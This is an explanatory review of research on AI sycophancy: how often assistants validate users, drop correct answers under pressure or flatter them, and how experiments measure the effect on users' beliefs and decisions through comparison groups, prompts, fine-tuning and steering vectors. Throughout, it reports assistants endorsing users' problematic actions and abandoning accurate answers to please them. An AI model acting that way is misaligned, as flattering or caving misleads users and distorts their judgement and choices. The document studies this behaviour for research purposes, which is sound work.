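# Measuring how sycophantic AI assistants affect users' beliefs and decisions

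## Counting agreeable answers and what the count leaves open

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, flatter or validate its users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce replies by training on very large amounts of text. Developers then adjust these models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 specialists for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 89% thought this stage of training was the main cause of sycophancy. The problem became more widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because the replies had become too flattering.

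In most research on sycophancy, researchers send a model many prompts and record what share of its replies are too agreeable. This measures the assistant's behavior. To learn whether reading the replies changes people's beliefs, confidence, choices or habits, researchers need to study people.

### What researchers count

The oldest tests look at whether an assistant agrees with false claims. The assistant may accept a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France, or give the right answer and then drop it when the user objects. Researchers can check these replies against known facts. Another form of sycophancy is flattery, which is unearned praise for the user's intelligence, character or work, and it can appear in an otherwise correct reply. An assistant can also validate a user's actions by telling her she is in the right about something she has done or plans to do.

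*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. A test for false claims can miss this kind of sycophancy. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user.

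Specialists disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise of the user. They also asked 106 specialists to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer under pushback scored highest, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21. The raters differed so much that the reliability of a single specialist's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

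Which assistant ranks as the most sycophantic can depend on the test. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that SycEval, a test that disputes a model's answers in mathematics and medicine, found sycophancy in 58% of interactions, with Google's Gemini highest at 62%. ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, ranked Gemini lowest for sycophancy. SycEval's 58% includes cases in which the user was right and the model moved to the correct answer.

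### The prevalence study of Cheng and colleagues

The best-known count of how often AI models validate users is the first study in Cheng and colleagues' paper, published in *Science* in March 2026. It covers 11 models: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and seven models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title describes the method more fully.

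The prompts came from three collections. The first contained questions asking for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a newspaper columnist. The second contained posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the poster. The third contained statements mentioning a problematic action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

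For the first and third collections, GPT-4o sorted every reply into one of four categories: it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not endorse it, endorsed it only by implication, or was neutral or irrelevant. The measure, the action endorsement rate, uses the first two categories only:

action endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

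For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer with only one of the forum's two verdicts, so the rate is the share of posts whose author the model cleared.

| Prompts | Number | Rate for people | Average rate for the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors lost the vote | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements mentioning a problematic action | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

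Cheng and colleagues describe the result for advice questions as 48% higher than the human rate. By the preprint's counts, the difference is 48 percentage points: the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time and people 39%, so the models did so more than twice as often. The 0% in the second row follows from the choice of posts, and "people" in that row means the voters of one English-language forum. Individual models also differed widely from the averages, with Qwen's model endorsing 22% of the problematic actions and DeepSeek's 71%.

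The formula leaves out implicit and neutral replies, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 69% of the human replies. Dividing the explicit endorsements by all replies instead lowers the models' figure from 87% to about 25% and the human figure from 39% to about 12%. The models still endorse about twice as often as people, though two of the smaller ones (Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) no longer exceed the human rate. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason for the exclusion, because two human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate endorsement from its absence, but on 49% when they had to use all four categories. Still, the 87% covers only replies with an explicit verdict on the user, and most replies had none, so it does not mean that nearly nine in ten pieces of advice take the user's side.

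### Newer models

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. Evidence on the successors is patchier because researchers have since used different measures.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on posts from the same Reddit forum. They counted four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and absolving whichever party to a quarrel is writing. They sent each prompt through the programming interface that researchers normally use and through the consumer website. ChatGPT's pooled rate was 64% through the programming interface and 82% through the website. Claude's rose from 45% to 64% and Gemini's from 47% to 57%, while DeepSeek's fell from 68% to 61%. Even a careful count can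 therefore overstate or understate the sycophancy that ordinary users see.

Longer conversations reveal more sycophancy. For *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five exchanges, in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. The failure rate ran from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nearly all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. Because the scenarios are deliberately hard, the rates measure resistance to pressure, not how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's rate from 27% to 3%, but its failures to acknowledge what users had said about their feelings rose from 1% to 16% of the scenarios that tested for them. Some of what looks like sycophancy is ordinary kindness, and a count that doesn't separate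 the two will give colder models better scores.

Agreement with plain falsehoods has become rare in the simpler tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates of zero in 22 of 24 comparisons covering GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet on ten advice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 with standard step-by-step reasoning validated the user in 80% of cases, against 30% for people. Ten questions are very few, but the contrast fits the larger studies. Anthropic's own audit, summarised in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every one of the many models it compares gives more considerations for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend by release date since 2024.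 None of these figures is an action endorsement rate, so they don't show whether the 51% rate on Reddit posts has since changed.

### From a reply to a harm

A California bill, SB 1119, defines sycophancy by its effect on people, as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". As Ye and colleagues point out, enforcing such a rule requires knowing which replies have that effect, and counting agreeable replies doesn't show this. For a reply to cause harm, the user has to read it, believe it, change a belief or become more confident, act differently as a result, and end up worse off.

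Suppose a woman tells her flatmate, who works from home, to pay two thirds of the heating bill, and he is annoyed. She asks an AI assistant whether she was unfair and requests a draft message to him. The assistant says her demand is completely reasonable and writes the message. A researcher counting endorsements would count this reply as an endorsement.

The endorsement harms her only if five things happen. She has to read it, and she may scroll straight down to the draft instead. She has to believe it, and she may not if she has noticed that the assistant takes her side in everything. It has to make her surer, which it can't do if she was already certain before she asked. She then has to send a message she would otherwise have left unsent, but she may let the matter drop because she likes her flatmate more than she minds the money. Finally, the message has to lead to a bad result, such as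 him moving out and leaving her with the whole rent, but he may instead look at the meter, decide that she has a point and pay. If each step happened half the time, about 3 endorsements in 100 would end in harm. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between a heating bill and a medical decision.

A count can also be too low. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, but the endorsement rate leaves those replies out. The woman might have been just as sure of herself if the assistant had written the message without commenting on fairness.

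Asking people how an assistant comes across is one way to get closer to measuring its effect on them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire with three facets for this purpose, and assistants instructed to be highly sycophantic score higher on it. But people can notice flattery without changing their minds because of it. Measuring effects on beliefs and decisions requires experiments, such as those in the second half of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which look at how people judge their own conflicts.

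### Four tools for testing the effect

Experiments on these steps use a few of the same statistical tools. In a hypothetical experiment, 400 people who have each had a quarrel like the one over the heating bill talk it over with an assistant, then rate how right they were from 1 to 7.

In random assignment, chance decides who gets which assistant. Here, 200 people get a sycophantic one and 200 get a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the sycophantic assistant might have been more certain to begin with, at 5.0 against 4.6, and the researcher would find a difference of 0.4 that the assistant had not caused. Random assignment spreads such people across both groups, so any remaining difference at the start is due to chance, and researchers can estimate its likely size statistically.

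The effect size *d* is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely answers scatter around the average. If the group means are 5.0 and 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.6, *d* = 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.25. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group would feel more in the right than about 60% of the other group.

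A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured difference, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In the example, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.71, which excludes zero. With 50 people in each group, it would run from −0.23 to 1.03, so the same measured difference of 0.4 would be compatible with no effect. Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people for their live-chat experiment, aiming to detect a *d* of 0.1, but with two groups of 400 the interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the measured difference, so the experiment would usually miss a true effect that small.

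Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Suppose the assistants have no effect and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The team then has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, and readers need the preregistration to check whether the team had named that outcome in advance.

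## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher has to decide what to measure in participants and what the comparison group will get instead of the sycophantic assistant. These choices limit what the study can show, however many people take part. Two teams could test the same assistant on the same kind of people and report effects that differ by a factor of four because they compared it with different things.

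### What to measure

Most experiments measure beliefs because a rating takes seconds to collect and can shift within one conversation. In their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how right or wrong they had been in a conflict from their own lives.

A study needs a separate question about confidence because confidence can rise while the belief stays the same. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had participants guess the rule behind sets of three numbers over three rounds and rate each guess from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). A participant who guessed "numbers that go up by two" every time, but rated the guess 50, then 65, then 80, would have become much surer of the same belief, and the guesses alone would not show it.

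*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, combines belief and confidence in one score. Participants rate their confidence about each of a set of statements, and the score is positive if their belief is correct and negative if it is wrong. The score can rise because a participant drops a wrong belief or becomes more confident in a correct one, so the researchers also counted how many beliefs moved between wrong, neutral and correct.

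Intentions are closer to behaviour. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship with three statements: that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. All three begin with "I should", so they measure a sense of obligation at least as much as a plan, and participants can agree with them without having to act. The researchers also had people write a message to the other person in the conflict and counted how many apologised or admitted fault. Writing an apology takes more effort than agreeing with a statement, though in the experiments with made-up conflicts nobody received it.

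People are less likely to make a choice just for show when it has consequences. The participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made decisions in 30 tasks, most of which paid money. In one task, they chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In another, they chose how many counting tasks to do at 25 cents each, and then had to do them. The stakes were a few dollars, and some tasks were hypothetical, such as choosing between two cars to lease.

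Task performance is how well people do a task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had participants draft emails, for example to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revise them after feedback from an assistant. An AI grader then scored the drafts from 0 to 5 using the marking scheme of the TOEFL English test. Naveed and Fain told the assistant not to write or rewrite the emails, because the grades would otherwise have measured the assistant's writing.

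Dependence is the hardest outcome to measure. It means growing use of an assistant in place of one's own judgement or other people's advice, but researchers often ask only whether participants would use the assistant again, and people may say yes simply because it is useful. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring dependence by asking participants every week for three weeks how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from the people close to them. It also asked how much time participants spent with others, to distinguish a change in preference from actual withdrawal. Trust is a separate outcome, since a person can trust an assistant and rarely use it.

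### When a change is a harm

None of these measures shows by itself that anyone is worse off. For example, an assistant's praise might make the woman who told her flatmate to pay two thirds of the heating bill more confident that she was fair. If he runs the heating all day while she is at the office, her belief may have become more accurate. A researcher needs some standard other than the rating itself to call the change a harm.

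A known right answer is the clearest standard for judging users' beliefs. In Batista and Griffiths' task, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The guess "even numbers that go up by two" was therefore wrong, and growing confidence in it was a measurable mistake. When people ask an assistant for reassurance, their question rarely has a known right answer.

A study can also use payment to define a good decision. In one task from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants estimated a probability after seeing some evidence and earned $3 if they came within 5 percentage points of the mathematically correct figure. But a larger payoff isn't always a better decision. Someone who keeps the whole $3 instead of sending part of it to a stranger ends up richer, but whether she chose well depends on what she cares about. For such tasks, the paper measures how certain participants are that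 they made the best choice for themselves, and treats a rise in certainty as an improvement. Batista and Griffiths, however, treat a rise in confidence without progress towards the rule as harm. A rise in confidence therefore can't show by itself whether decisions got better or worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* has some further support for its reading, because accuracy also rose on the tasks with right answers, but that doesn't establish that people chose better on the tasks without them.

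For moral questions, researchers often compare participants' judgments with other people's consensus. In vignette experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged all four authors to be in the wrong, so participants who came to feel more in the right moved away from the consensus.

The human consensus used as a baseline depends on who is asked. After a reader named Meng raised questions about the human baseline, Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the assistant to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider, so any single baseline is imperfect. They had used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and report that paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether close friends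 would side with the user more or less often.

The live-chat experiment had no consensus to judge participants against, because they brought their own conflicts and the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous ones in which reasonable people could support either party. The experiment can show that an assistant made people feel more in the right, but not that any given participant was mistaken. There is still reason for concern, because if one party can be more in the right only when the other is less so, and both come away from their assistants feeling more in the right, at least one of them has moved in the wrong direction. Ibrahim and colleagues instead chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This makes it more likely that validation is unwarranted, but doesn't prove it in any single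 case.

Researchers could also ask people to judge their own decisions later. For example, they could ask the woman a month after the conversation whether she wishes she had never sent the message. This standard respects her values and works even where no outsider could judge her decision. But the assistant may have influenced her later judgement too. If it thoroughly persuaded her that she was right, she may never regret sending the message.

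### What to compare it with

In a hypothetical study, a researcher recruits 1,000 people who recently quarrelled with someone they live with and randomly assigns them to five groups of 200. One group has no chat, and the other four each discuss the quarrel with a different assistant. Everyone then rates their agreement with the statement "I was right" from 1 to 7.

| Group | Average rating | Sycophantic average minus this average |
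|---|---|---|
| No chat | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Neutral assistant | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Default assistant | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Sycophantic assistant | 4.7 | – |
| Challenging assistant | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The "effect of sycophancy" can correctly be calculated as 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 or 1.2, depending on the comparison. Statistical significance also depends on the comparison. If the standard deviation is 1.6, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.31 on either side of each difference. The interval for the 0.3 difference from the default assistant just includes zero, while the other three easily exclude it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3, the researcher would need about 450 people in each group, compared with about 30 for a difference of 1.2.

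Measuring the effect of ordinary AI advice requires a group with no chat. The effect is the default average minus the no-chat average, here 0.4, and is probably what a parent or regulator would want to know. The sycophantic average minus the no-chat average is 0.7, which is the effect of a conversation with an unusually agreeable assistant. Both figures also include the other effects of having a conversation, which come from new information, a few more minutes of thought, and the effort of putting the quarrel into words.

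Rathje and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a set of three experiments on political opinions. Their control group also talked to a chatbot, but about owning cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. This controls for the experience of chatting, but not for the time the other groups spent thinking about politics. A person without a chatbot might ask a friend or search the web, so "no chat" only roughly represents life without AI.

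Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a default one measures the effect of extra sycophancy, which is 0.3 points in the example. A developer deciding whether to make a product more agreeable needs this number. But default assistants are already fairly sycophantic. On one of the tests Naveed and Fain ran, the default assistant agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 90% for their most sycophantic version. A difference of zero would therefore not show that the default assistant has no effect. If the default assistant's average in the example had also been 4.7, extra sycophancy would have had no effect, but both assistants would have left people 0.7 points surer than no chat did. The default assistant also differs between studies, and even within them. Rathje and colleagues used GPT-4o in their first experiment and GPT-5 in their second, while Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini.

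Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral assistant for comparison because affirmation and challenge may each affect people. A neutral assistant does neither, so any difference should come from active affirmation, which accounts for 0.6 points in the example. However, few people use a neutral assistant, so the comparison is better for identifying the cause of an effect than for predicting what would happen if a company changed its product.

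The largest difference, 1.2, is between the sycophantic and challenging assistants, and it measures the effect of affirmation relative to disapproval. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison in their live-chat experiment. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". With only these two groups, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from affirmation. In the example, the sycophantic assistant raised ratings by 0.7 compared with no chat, and the challenging one lowered them by 0.5. If the no-chat average had been 4.7, the same as the sycophantic group's, the difference between the assistants would still be 1.2, but disapproval would have caused all of it.

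*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out that Cheng and colleagues' design doesn't identify the effect of consulting an AI compared with deciding without one. This criticism is correct, but it matters less for the vignettes than for the live chats. In the vignettes, the disapproving reply matched the Reddit users' verdict, so the study was roughly comparing bad advice with good advice, which is a useful comparison. In the live chats, the disapproving assistant disapproved of the user whoever was at fault, so it also gave bad advice when the user was blameless.

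Some studies use comparisons other than these four. Naveed and Fain built an "objective" assistant that judges claims on their merits and disagrees only when it has a reason to. Unlike a neutral assistant, it takes sides, so how much it differs from a sycophantic one depends on how often users are right. If they nearly always are, both assistants will mostly agree with them. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied two components of sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. The assistant's tone was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. "Neutral" here describes only the tone, so a neutral assistant could still adopt the user's position.

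| Study | Main outcomes | Comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair, trust, wish to return | Challenging (disapproving) |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, experiments 1 and 2 | Political attitudes, certainty, enjoyment | Default; challenging; chat about pets |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Preference for AI or human advice, satisfaction with social life | Neutral; challenging; no chat |
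| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Choices, accuracy, confidence | Default; no chat |
| Batista and Griffiths | Finding the rule, confidence | Default; evidence against the user's guess; evidence unrelated to the guess |
| Naveed and Fain | Opinions, confidence, email quality, ratings of the assistant | Default; objective |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Correct beliefs weighted by confidence | Less sycophantic assistant |
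| Sun | Trust, perceived authenticity | Neutral manner; consistent position |

### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because users tend to take "neutral" replies as implicit approval. As their preprint explains, a user might write "I think X. What should I do?" and get suggestions that don't question X. The reply contains no praise, but the user can reasonably conclude that the assistant saw nothing wrong with X. Most disagreements between the two annotators who checked the endorsement counts were also about whether a reply was neutral or implicitly endorsed the user.

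Cheng and Lee, who co-wrote that paper, later worked with Ibrahim on the study that did use a neutral assistant. The newer study defines neutrality by the assistant's behavior. The assistant presents several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removes any validating language left in its replies. Because an assistant can meet this definition and still come across as approving, the researchers also asked participants in the three-week study how much their assistant had validated and challenged them.

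If people read neutral replies as mild approval, the comparison will usually understate the effect of affirmation. Suppose that, in the invented example, talking the quarrel through lowers ratings by 0.1 and the implied approval in the neutral replies raises them by 0.2, giving the neutral average of 4.1. Without that approval, the average would be 3.9, and the effect of affirmation would be 0.8 instead of 0.6. A clear difference from a neutral assistant would then be convincing evidence of an effect, but failing to find a difference would not rule one out. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because people who are used to praise from chatbots may take its absence as criticism.

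Presenting several perspectives isn't always even-handed. If a user has pasted a former supervisor's signature onto a document, an assistant that gives equal space to the arguments for and against doing so favours the user.

Neutrality is easier to achieve when the assistant's contribution doesn't depend on what the user thinks. In one of Batista and Griffiths' conditions, the assistant showed number sequences from a list prepared in advance, whatever rule the participant had guessed. Advice about a quarrel can't be prepared this way because it has to respond to the user's story, but researchers can still check whether the assistant favours whoever is speaking. Naveed and Fain used pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides and counted how often an assistant told both posters they weren't at fault. An assistant that often does this isn't neutral, even if each reply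 sounds balanced. Researchers still need to ask participants whether they felt vindicated, because even an assistant that passes this check may leave them feeling that way.

A no-chat group helps show how much a supposedly neutral assistant affects people, if the group answers the same questions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys. The researchers could compare them with the other groups on outcomes measured at the end, such as how well other people understood them, but not on the weekly question about preferring AI or human advice. On that question, the researchers can say how the sycophantic assistant differed from the neutral one, but not whether the neutral one also increased people's preference for AI advice.

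## Making assistants that differ in sycophancy

Once researchers have chosen a comparison, they need assistants that differ in sycophancy and, ideally, in nothing else. They can prepare the replies in advance, instruct a model, edit its output, retrain it, or alter its internal calculations while it runs. All of these methods tend to change things other than agreement, so researchers have to check how the resulting assistants differ.

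### Fixed written replies

In their vignette experiment, Cheng and colleagues used prewritten replies instead of a live assistant. They took replies in which GPT-4o had sided with the author of a Reddit post, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to say that the author was in the wrong. The rewrites followed a human commenter's arguments but kept GPT-4o's style. GPT-4o then wrote a second version of every reply in the tone of a close friend. This produced 16 texts, one for each combination of four posts, two verdicts and two tones.

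With fixed replies, everyone in a group reads the same words, and participants can't persuade the assistant to change its verdict. Researchers can also vary one feature at a time. Cheng and colleagues presented each verdict in both tones, so they could check whether friendliness mattered. It made no detectable difference to participants' judgements of the conflict, though it had small effects on their trust in the assistant and their wish to return to it.

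This design is less realistic because participants have to imagine themselves in someone else's quarrel and can't reply. The results also rest on only 16 texts, so if one contains an unusually persuasive argument, its influence counts as part of the effect of sycophancy.

### System prompts and edited replies

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the conversation, and users normally don't see it. Cheng and colleagues used system prompts for their live chats, and Ibrahim and colleagues used them for the sycophantic assistant in their three-week study. A prompt takes minutes to write, works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain freely, and lets participants discuss their own problems.

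But the model's training and the participant's requests can both weaken the prompt's effect. A participant who writes "stop agreeing with me" may get a different assistant from the one the researchers assigned. People who write such things probably differ from those who don't, so the assistants may stop behaving as assigned mostly with one type of participant.

The main obstacle to making Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant was that training leaves a model leaning towards the user, even without instructions about whose side to take. They therefore used a second call to GPT-4o to remove the validating language from each answer. If an answer began "It makes sense that you're hurt" and went on to suggest ways of confronting a friend, the second call should delete the opening, but it wouldn't necessarily add the possibility that the friend had done nothing wrong.

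For the challenging assistant, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user told the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. The model then replied as if the participant had asked for criticism.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, so that the new behaviour no longer depends on an instruction. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to be warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts, and trained the models on the rewritten replies.

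The original and warm models answered questions with known answers. In some versions, the user added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. Most of the 11-point increase therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and only about 4 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

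Several checks suggested that warmth caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except for one small model on the knowledge test. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than fine-tuning.

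These experiments measured the models, not their effect on users. In a human study, fine-tuned assistants would keep the trained behaviour through a long conversation. But training can also change a model in unintended ways, so the checks on length and general ability matter.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors let researchers set the strength of a behaviour with a number. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers multiply by a chosen factor, λ, and add to the activations at one layer:

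steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0. A positive λ pushes its replies towards the behaviour, and a negative λ pushes them away.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a vector for relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They trained it on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other cool and formal, until adding the vector made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

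The vector gave finer control than prompts. Increasing λ by 1 raised an AI grader's score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Prompts that described equivalent levels in words raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The vector was also harder to override. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model's scores shifted by less than 0.25 points, while prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5.

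Testing several levels of a trait can reveal effects that don't grow steadily. Kirk and colleagues used five values of λ in a four-week trial and found that attachment to the assistant peaked at a moderate value, which a comparison of only the two extremes would have missed.

Researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to add a steering vector, so those outside the companies can't do this with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading systems. Their vector targeted relationship-seeking rather than agreement, so the trial shows what steering can do for this kind of research but doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy.

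### The bundling problem

Suppose the woman who told her flatmate to pay two thirds of the heating bill asks two assistants whether she was fair. The sycophantic one writes, "Completely fair! He's home all day, so of course he should pay more." The neutral one writes that a flat needs some heating no matter who is home, that her flatmate may feel she changed the rules without asking him, and that she could check old bills to see how much his days at home add to the cost.

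If she ends up more certain after the sycophantic reply, the cause could be the agreement, the cheerful tone or the shortness of the reply. It could also be that the reply didn't mention that she could check the old bills or present her flatmate's side. The experiment would measure the combined effect of all these differences.

Such bundles occur in actual studies. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant in their live chats mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the disapproving one did. It brought up that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Participants may therefore have been less willing to apologise because of what the assistant left out rather than because of its approval.

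In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues sensibly gave all the assistants identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, but the sycophantic assistant's advice was still more self-focused and less considerate of others. This difference is hard to avoid, because an assistant that agrees with one side of a quarrel is less likely to explain the other side's view.

Some of the bundling comes from the models. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher made models warmer, the models also agreed more with false beliefs. When Kirk and colleagues increased a model's relationship-seeking from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. One likely reason is that models learn from what people write, and people often soften the truth when they are being kind.

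Whether bundling matters depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a more agreeable chatbot wants to know the effect of the whole bundle, because that is what its users would get, so the study's bundle has to resemble the company's. Someone trying to make chatbots less harmful needs to know which part causes the harm. A friendly assistant that also explained the flatmate's view might do no harm if the cause is the missing counterarguments, but adding his view might not be enough if the cause is the praise.

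Researchers can separate the parts of sycophancy by varying them independently, as Cheng and colleagues did with verdict and tone and Sun did with compliments and changes of position. Different parts may affect different outcomes. Hedrih reports that in the experiments on political opinions, validation drove people's enjoyment of the sycophantic chatbots. Researchers can also measure the parts together, for example by counting the arguments on each side, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* does.

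Adjusting for reply length or tone afterwards is less reliable in live chats than it was for the warm models' answers to fixed questions. Reply length depends partly on what the participant wrote, so adjusting for it can bring back differences between participants that random assignment had removed.

### Checking the manipulation

A manipulation check tests whether the assistants differed as intended. A thorough one also tests whether they stayed alike in other respects.

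Researchers can test their assistants on benchmarks before recruiting participants. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that their sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, which supports applying their results to real products. Kirk and colleagues ran their steered model on 12 benchmarks. With λ between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, so participants were unlikely to be reacting to a less capable assistant. Performance fell further at −1.5 and 1.5, and they left those settings out of the trial. But benchmark prompts may be very different from what participants write.

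Rating the transcripts avoids this problem because it covers the conversations that took place. Ibrahim and colleagues had an AI model judge a sample of them. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each reply mentioned the other person's perspective, and had two experts label 100 replies to check its labels. The experts agreed with each other on 85% of the replies. One agreed with GPT-4o on 85% and the other on 94%. A transcript can still contain praise that the participant skipped or took as politeness.

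Participants' ratings show how they perceived the assistants. At the end of the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues subtracted each assistant's rating for challenge from its rating for validation. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 297 people rated conversations on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The ratings rose with λ, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend.

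People don't always recognise sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, 7% of participants who talked to the sycophantic assistant described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving one. So even if participants notice no difference between the assistants, the assistants may have behaved differently. Asking about sycophancy too early can also reveal the study's purpose, which is a reason to ask at the end.

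### Whether benchmark differences reach users

Naveed and Fain tested the same four versions of one model on a set of benchmarks and then in two studies with people. The default assistant had no system prompt. The objective assistant was told to hold its position unless the user gave a new reason. The soft-sycophantic assistant was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. The hard-sycophantic assistant was told to agree even when it had doubts, never say the user was wrong, and back down if challenged.

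| Benchmark result | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct final answers under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
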